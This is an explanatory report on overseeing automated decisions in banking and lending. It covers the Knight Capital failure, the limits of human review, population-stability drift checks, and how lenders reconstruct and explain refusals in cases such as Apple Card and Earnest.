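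A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the setting switched on the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

Knight had some of the right controls but had not connected them to the router. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them, together more than 3,300 times the limit. At an even pace, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too quickly for any employee to react, though an automatic stop could have.

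The main monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it. It did not display the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Staff did not generally read such messages, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its engineers looked for the fault while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there too and made the problem worse. A firm should therefore test its fallback in advance, and stop a fast system before diagnosing it.

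The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, such a check can block further orders once the router has bought 1,000, even if nobody has identified the fault. Investigators could fully explain the failure, but only after Knight had lost the money. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

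### Reviewing 10,000 payments a day

A bank might instead have a person check every payment its fraud model flags. Reviewing 10,000 payments a day at five minutes each takes about 833 hours, which would require about 119 people working seven productive hours each. Payments also arrive at weekends, and an employee works perhaps 220 days a year, so the bank would have to employ nearly 200 people. If it cut the review to one minute, 24 people a day would be enough, but they would barely have time to open the customer's recent transactions.

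Even a fully staffed review can increase the number of errors. Suppose the system recommends blocking or releasing each of 10,000 flagged payments, and 500 of its recommendations (5%) are wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of these errors, which leaves 200. But they also overturn 4% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which adds 380. The bank ends up with 580 wrong decisions instead of 500.

The bank can do better by reviewing fewer payments. Suppose it sends only the 1,000 most doubtful cases to reviewers, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. With the same skill, reviewers correct 180 errors and introduce 28, which leaves 348 errors in total. This takes 12 people a day. With 48 people, the bank could give each case 20 minutes, long enough to phone the customer. It should also check a random sample of the other 9,000, because the system's decisions can be wrong even when its confidence scores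 are high.

### Whether reviewers correct AI errors

These calculations depend on how well people spot a system's mistakes. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

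The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. To imitate a job, each applicant added up numbers for five minutes. To imitate a loan, each received money that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how well applicants would do. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

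Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they did not follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's grades.

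The AI still influenced whom the professionals chose. Working alone, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight therefore failed, because people ignored much good advice and still adopted some of the AI's bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Their results also show that these preferences affected choices just as much when people had no AI. Participants had only a few euros at stake, while real underwriters have more information and managers who check their work, so the effects may be larger or smaller at a bank.

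In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they wanted guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. A bank could fix both problems. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

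Other evidence is mixed. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They also cite child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports that explanations about fairness made people's AI-assisted decisions fairer. A warning like the one in the Joint Research Centre's experiment may not be enough, but a better explanation might help.

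A bank can test its reviewers by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. If a reviewer approves 18 of 20 planted errors, the bank knows that the review is not working. High approval rates alone don't show that a review is failing. The FSB draft suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything, but an approval rate of 99% is reasonable if the system is right 99% of the time.

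Planted cases work less well for discrimination, because reviewers may have no agreed answer to check against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight to cover fundamental rights, while EU discrimination law relies heavily on context and judges' intuition. This makes it hard to tell whether the AI has unduly influenced a reviewer.

### Officials' doubts and the case for keeping review

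In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB questioned whether a person should approve each AI decision, an approach known as "human in the loop". They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

The workload and the experiments both support this view. A reviewer with one minute per case can sign the file but has little control over the decision, and the signature may lead managers to think that the system needs no other safeguards. Someone who answers for the whole system has a reason to pay for limits, alerts and a reliable way to stop it. The FSB draft, published three weeks later, similarly holds that firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring. But accountability mostly takes effect after the harm. The UK regime allows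 managers to be penalised, but this does not undo the harm to a customer who spent the weekend without a working card.

The best argument for keeping human review is that a person can find information the system lacks. A fraud reviewer can ask the customer about a payment, and an underwriter can learn that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave. The Berlin research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. EU and UK customers can also demand human intervention in many fully automated decisions, so firms need people who can overturn those decisions.

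EDPS (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, lists training, expertise, explainable outputs and a clear interface as conditions reviewers need to do this well. A bank that gives its 12 fraud reviewers these things and time to make a phone call gets more from them than from 119 people who see only the information the model has. The officials' criticism applies to routine review, but much less to review of selected cases by people with additional information.

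### What the Financial Stability Board asks for

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT, it contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governing AI across a firm and eight on managing each system from selection onwards. Under the guidance, firms should understand how their systems produce outcomes, prefer explainable models where appropriate, and add controls where they cannot see enough of how a system works. They should also test and monitor systems regularly, and match human supervision to each system's risk, complexity and autonomy. After the consultation, the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

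The FSB's June draft treats approval of every decision as only one form of oversight, suited to cases such as health insurance claims, where accuracy may matter more than speed. For routine customer questions, a person might step in only when the system's confidence is low or the customer seems frustrated. Customers should also have a way to appeal, which can reveal errors that staff missed.

The draft suggests giving each agent its own identifier, restricting its direct access to payment systems and watching which records it opens. If a refund agent starts reading mortgage files, the bank should investigate even if every refund has been correct. The draft also recommends that staff who built a system should not monitor it after launch.

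The practices are not binding, and the draft lets firms set the numbers. For example, it suggests human approval for agents' transactions "above a certain value" but does not specify the value. This makes the guidance easy for a small insurer to adapt, but a supervisor would need something more to judge whether a £100 limit is too high.

### Measuring drift with the population stability index

Sudden faults are easier to notice than drift, which can develop over months. Lenders often look for it with the population stability index (PSI), which compares how a model's scores are spread across bands now with how they were spread in a reference period:

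$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of applicants in band $i$ during the reference period, $a_i$ is the share now, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. If the shares have not changed, the index is zero.

Suppose that at launch, 50% of a lender's applicants were in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle band and 20% in the high-risk band. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

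| Risk band | At launch | Now | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(0.30/0.30) | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | 0.063 |

Lenders customarily investigate when the index exceeds 0.1 and treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. A value of 0.063 would not trigger an alert, even though the high-risk band has grown by half. If the lender receives 10,000 applications a month and refuses everyone in that band, it now refuses 3,000 people instead of 2,000.

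The usual thresholds also stay the same regardless of the number of applicants. With 10,000 a month, chance would typically produce an index below 0.001 in this example, so 0.063 is a real change. For a small lender with 100 applicants a month and ten equal bands, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance in about one month out of three. Each lender should set its threshold from its own usual variation and add a separate alert on the refusal rate, which measures the harm more directly.

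### Harms the index misses

The index measures change, so it cannot detect a model that has been unfair from the start. If a lender has always refused too many self-employed people, the index can stay at zero for years.

The index also uses only the scores, not what happened afterwards. If fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary purchases, the fraud model gives their payments low scores, the spread of scores barely changes, and the bank notices the problem only when customers report the losses.

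The index can also stay low when a small group is harmed. The supplier's update raised refusals of self-employed applicants from 30% to 42%, but with "accepted" and "refused" as the two bands, the index for all applicants is below 0.001. For the self-employed alone it is about 0.063, still too low to trigger the customary alert, so the lender has to compare the groups' refusal rates directly.

To check whether a gap in refusal rates is justified, the lender can compare default rates among borrowers to whom the model gave similar scores. Suppose that among borrowers with an estimated default risk of 20–25%, 22% of employees default but only 12% of self-employed people do. The model is then overestimating the risk of self-employed people and probably refusing some who should have been approved. With 400 self-employed borrowers, chance typically moves their default rate by about 1.6 percentage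 points, so it is very unlikely to explain the 10-point difference in defaults.

Lenders wait a long time to learn whether a decision was right, although early missed payments give a hint. Fraud teams can act sooner. If a bank finds that it blocks 0.9% of genuine payments by customers who regularly send money abroad, but only 0.3% of everyone else's, it can look for the cause that week and send doubtful cases to its reviewers in the meantime.

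A firm that compares many groups will get some false alarms. With 50 groups and a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, two or three groups will appear to have a problem in a typical round even if none does. The firm can require a gap to appear in two successive periods before it changes the model, unless the gap is large enough to justify acting immediately. It may also lack the data to compare some groups, since many lenders do not record customers' ethnicity. They can estimate it from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates can hide a real difference.

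## Answering a customer, regulator or court after the event

The lender refused the self-employed plumber a loan in April, a month after its supplier updated the credit model. Suppose the plumber complains on 1 September. The lender has eight weeks to reply, and if the plumber rejects its answer, the Financial Ombudsman Service can decide what is fair and reasonable. A regulator or a court may later want the same evidence.

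### Finding out what happened

Before anyone investigates, the lender should suspend automatic deletion for the plumber's file, copy it, and ask the supplier to keep both versions of the model. An employee who corrects the plumber's record before it is copied may overwrite the data the model used.

The lender can then go through that data with the plumber, which is the easiest check and sometimes settles the matter. The German science news service idw reports that 31% of the individual matters people raised with the credit agency SCHUFA in 2023 concerned negative entries. SCHUFA found 15% of those complaints justified and corrected its data.

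If the data are right, the lender has to establish which model, risk limit, automatic refusal rules and list of reason codes it was using when it made the decision. An approximate date may not be enough. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the US student lender Earnest, records that one of Earnest's models stopped using a disputed variable on 13 September 2017. If Earnest refused two similar applicants a week apart that month, they could need different explanations.

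Suppose the lender runs the updated model on the plumber's stored inputs and gets the original estimate, a 28% risk of default, which is above the limit of 25%. The log shows that no underwriter saw the file. The old version gives 21%, so the update changed the outcome. The lender then changes only "self-employed" to "employed" and gets 22% from the new version, so the plumber would have been accepted as an employee.

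The test should change the factor that the complaint is about. The plumber wants to know whether self-employment mattered, and a test showing that another £20,000 of income would have helped doesn't answer that.

### Questions about one case and questions about many

These reruns explain the refusal, but they do not show that it was wrong, because self-employed borrowers might really default more often. To find out, the lender needs data on many borrowers.

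| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the lender have the right data about me? | The stored inputs, checked with the customer |
| Why did it refuse me? | The reconstructed decision |
| Would it have accepted me as an employee? | A rerun with that fact changed |
| Are self-employed people this risky? | Default rates among many borrowers with similar scores |
| Does the lender treat women worse than men? | Outcomes for many women and men |
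| Whom else did the fault affect? | Both versions of the model, run on every application in the period |

The dispute over Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issued for Apple, needed both kinds of evidence. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and the bank made new cardholders wait six months before asking for a higher limit. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days the bank reviewed both women's files again, raised their limits to match their husbands', and dropped the waiting period.

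The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated for more than a year and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The regulator asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator about discrimination. In each case the bank could name the factors, such as credit score, debts, income or missed payments, and none was unlawful. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

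Those explanations could not show whether the bank discriminated, because each might have looked reasonable even if the bank had applied a slightly stricter standard to women. The Department therefore analyzed nearly 400,000 applications from New York using regression, a statistical method that can compare women and men while holding their credit characteristics constant. It found no unlawful discrimination.

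The New York State Department of Financial Services criticised the bank's customer service and transparency. The bank could give its reasons to the regulator but had not given them to the customers. US law required it to explain a refusal, but not a low limit. The bank and Apple have since published the kinds of data they consider and set up a programme that gives some refused applicants steps towards approval. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 of them had obtained a card.

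Raising the two limits so quickly may also have made the original decisions look like mistakes. A firm that reverses a decision should tell the customer whether it found an error, received new information or made an exception.

### What a comparison holds constant

The lender Earnest dropped the cohort default rate, which is the average rate of loan defaults at an applicant's college, from its model. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that using this variable made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.

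Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from Black graduates and 1,000 from white graduates, and 600 of the Black applicants and 300 of the white applicants went to colleges with high default rates. The lender refuses 40% of applicants from those colleges and 10% of everyone else, so it refuses 280 Black applicants and 190 white ones. A regression that omits the college's default rate shows a gap of nine percentage points. Controlling for that rate removes the gap, because the lender treats Black and white graduates of the same kind of college alike.

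Both results are correct, because the lender applies its rule evenly but the rule disadvantages one group more. Anyone who relies on such a study should find out which facts it held constant and whether the lender had a good reason to use them. The New York report acknowledges that ordinary credit data can reflect past discrimination, even when a lender uses the data lawfully.

PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has raised the same concern about newer data, warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. But changes to Regulation B took effect in July 2026, so a claim about unequal effects like the one against Earnest would now have to rely more on state law.

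### How failures come to light

Earnest's refusal letters had a different problem, which a regulator could find without statistics. When employees refused an application by hand, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At times the menu lacked some of the educational variables the models used, such as the cohort default rate and the school's rank. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, employees who could not find the real reason picked another one.

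Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to give a specific one. An employee then had to work out the reason "without insight as to why the model declined the application". An auditor can look for this fault by comparing the credit model's inputs with the available reasons. If an input can lower the score but has no matching reason, some letters will probably be wrong.

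Until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the model, and Earnest also had no set way of recording when or why they did. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and without those records nobody can reliably explain such a difference afterwards, however simple the model was.

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) made the case public in July 2025. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay and to change its practices. It must keep an inventory of its underwriting models with their training data, parameters and dates of use, and store the inputs and predictions for each application. It must also document its lending decisions and keep those documents for four years. It needs methods to ensure that its credit models are interpretable and to check every reason in every refusal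 letter. The Attorney General may use the $2.5 million to compensate borrowers but does not have to, and the settlement does not require Earnest to reconsider applicants it refused.

In Europe, several cases began when a firm automatically refused people and then did not properly explain why. A Berlin bank's software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good SCHUFA score and a high, regular income. When the customer asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms and refused to say why it thought this person a bad risk. BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of Berlin's data protection commissioner, explains that the customer could not sensibly contest the decision without that information. The commissioner fined the bank €300,000, taking into account its high turnover and its deliberate design of the process. The bank accepted the fine and changed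 its procedures.

Hamburg's commissioner imposed a larger fine, €492,000, on a financial company that had automatically refused cards to several creditworthy customers and then answered their questions inadequately. The answers were boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) notes that the fine would have been much higher if the company had not cooperated and improved its process. Both regulators fined a company for what it failed to tell people, and neither reported that the software was too complex to explain.

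In an Austrian case, two companies each left the explanation to the other. In October 2023 an energy supplier welcomed a new customer by email, then rejected them within a minute because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. It told the applicant to take any questions to the agency. KSV1870 argued that it only supplied information and that the supplier had made the decision. The supplier argued that the rejection had no significant effect, because the applicant had found another contract, and that people could not assess up to 10,000 applications a month.

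The Datenschutzbehörde, the national data protection authority, found in *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025) that KSV1870 had made an unlawful automated decision by calculating and sending the score. It dismissed the same claim against the supplier, but found that both companies had failed to give the applicant the required explanation. It gave them four weeks to explain to the applicant, in terms an average person would understand, which personal data the score used, how each item affected it and what consequences the score could have.

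KSV1870 had already rechecked the score by hand and improved it after the applicant threatened to sue over false or incomplete data. Such a correction helps only that applicant unless the agency also records what was wrong, so that it can look for the same mistake in other people's scores.

### Finding and compensating the others

The lender in the plumber's case should expect that most of the people it wrongly refused will not complain, because they do not know about the update. Under its complaints rules, the FCA requires firms to look for causes that complaints share, and expects firms to consider customers who have not complained.

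The update caused a net increase of about 720 refusals of self-employed people between March and August. When the lender runs both versions on all 6,000 applications from this group, it might find 800 people whom only the new version refused and 80 whom only the old version would have refused. It has to contact all 800, but if one in 50 of them had complained, it would have heard from just 16.

If the lender's test on past borrowers shows that the new version was wrong about self-employed people, the lender should offer the 800 a new assessment. It should not just send them the money, because some have lost work or taken on other debts since they applied.

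A new offer may not make up for the loss. The Austrian supplier offered its rejected applicant a contract on different terms almost three months later, but the applicant had already signed a more expensive one elsewhere. If the plumber borrowed £5,000 from another lender for a year, repayable at the end, at 14% interest instead of 9%, the refusal cost him £250. The lender can ask each person what they did after the refusal and pay them any extra cost, with a fixed minimum for those who have no paperwork.

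The lender should report the fault to its board and the FCA, giving the cause, the number of people affected and the date by which it will have contacted them all. It should also tell the supplier, because other lenders may be using the same version.

### Why there are few decisions from 2026

These cases ended between 2021 and 2025. There seem to be few published decisions from 2026 in which a financial firm could not explain an AI outcome, although ombudsman and court rulings often get no press coverage. The news has mostly been criticism of the rules. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a campaign group, complained that the US bank regulator's new framework ignores the danger of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating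 AI*, accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules but argues that examiners already have tools they can use.

Delay is probably one cause of the lack of decisions. The Austrian authority ruled in 2025 on a refusal from 2023, and Earnest settled almost eight years after it dropped the disputed variable. Decisions about the language models and agents that firms introduced in 2026 may not appear until 2028 or later. Many disputes also end privately, because it is cheaper for a bank to raise one customer's limit than to defend its model in public. Many customers never learn that software refused them, so they have no reason to ask how it worked. The lack of decisions is therefore weak evidence that firms can explain their systems.

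### When part of the answer is lost

If the lender overwrote the plumber's inputs in June and its log holds only the 28%, the 25% limit and the model version, the lender cannot rerun the decision or calculate the reasons for it.

The lender's letter should say that an automated model estimated a 28% risk, that the lender refuses anyone above 25%, and that no employee reviewed the application. The lender should then admit that it no longer has the data behind the estimate, that this is its own fault, and that it cannot tell which facts led to the refusal. It must not give the most common reason code instead. Nor should it run the plumber's current data through the model and present the result as the reason for the April refusal.

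Statistics can partly replace the lost record. The lender refused 2,520 self-employed applicants in those six months, and the old version would have accepted 800 of them, so the plumber has roughly a one-in-three chance of being among those affected. This does not prove the complaint, but the lender was responsible for keeping the evidence, so it should give the plumber the same offer as the 800. The letter should also explain how to take the complaint to the ombudsman.

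In its evidence to a regulator or a court, the lender should separate what the log recorded, what later tests produced and what its staff infer from them. If the lender later found a backup showing that a missed payment, not self-employment, caused the refusal, it would have to correct an inference, but it would not have misled anyone about what its records contained.
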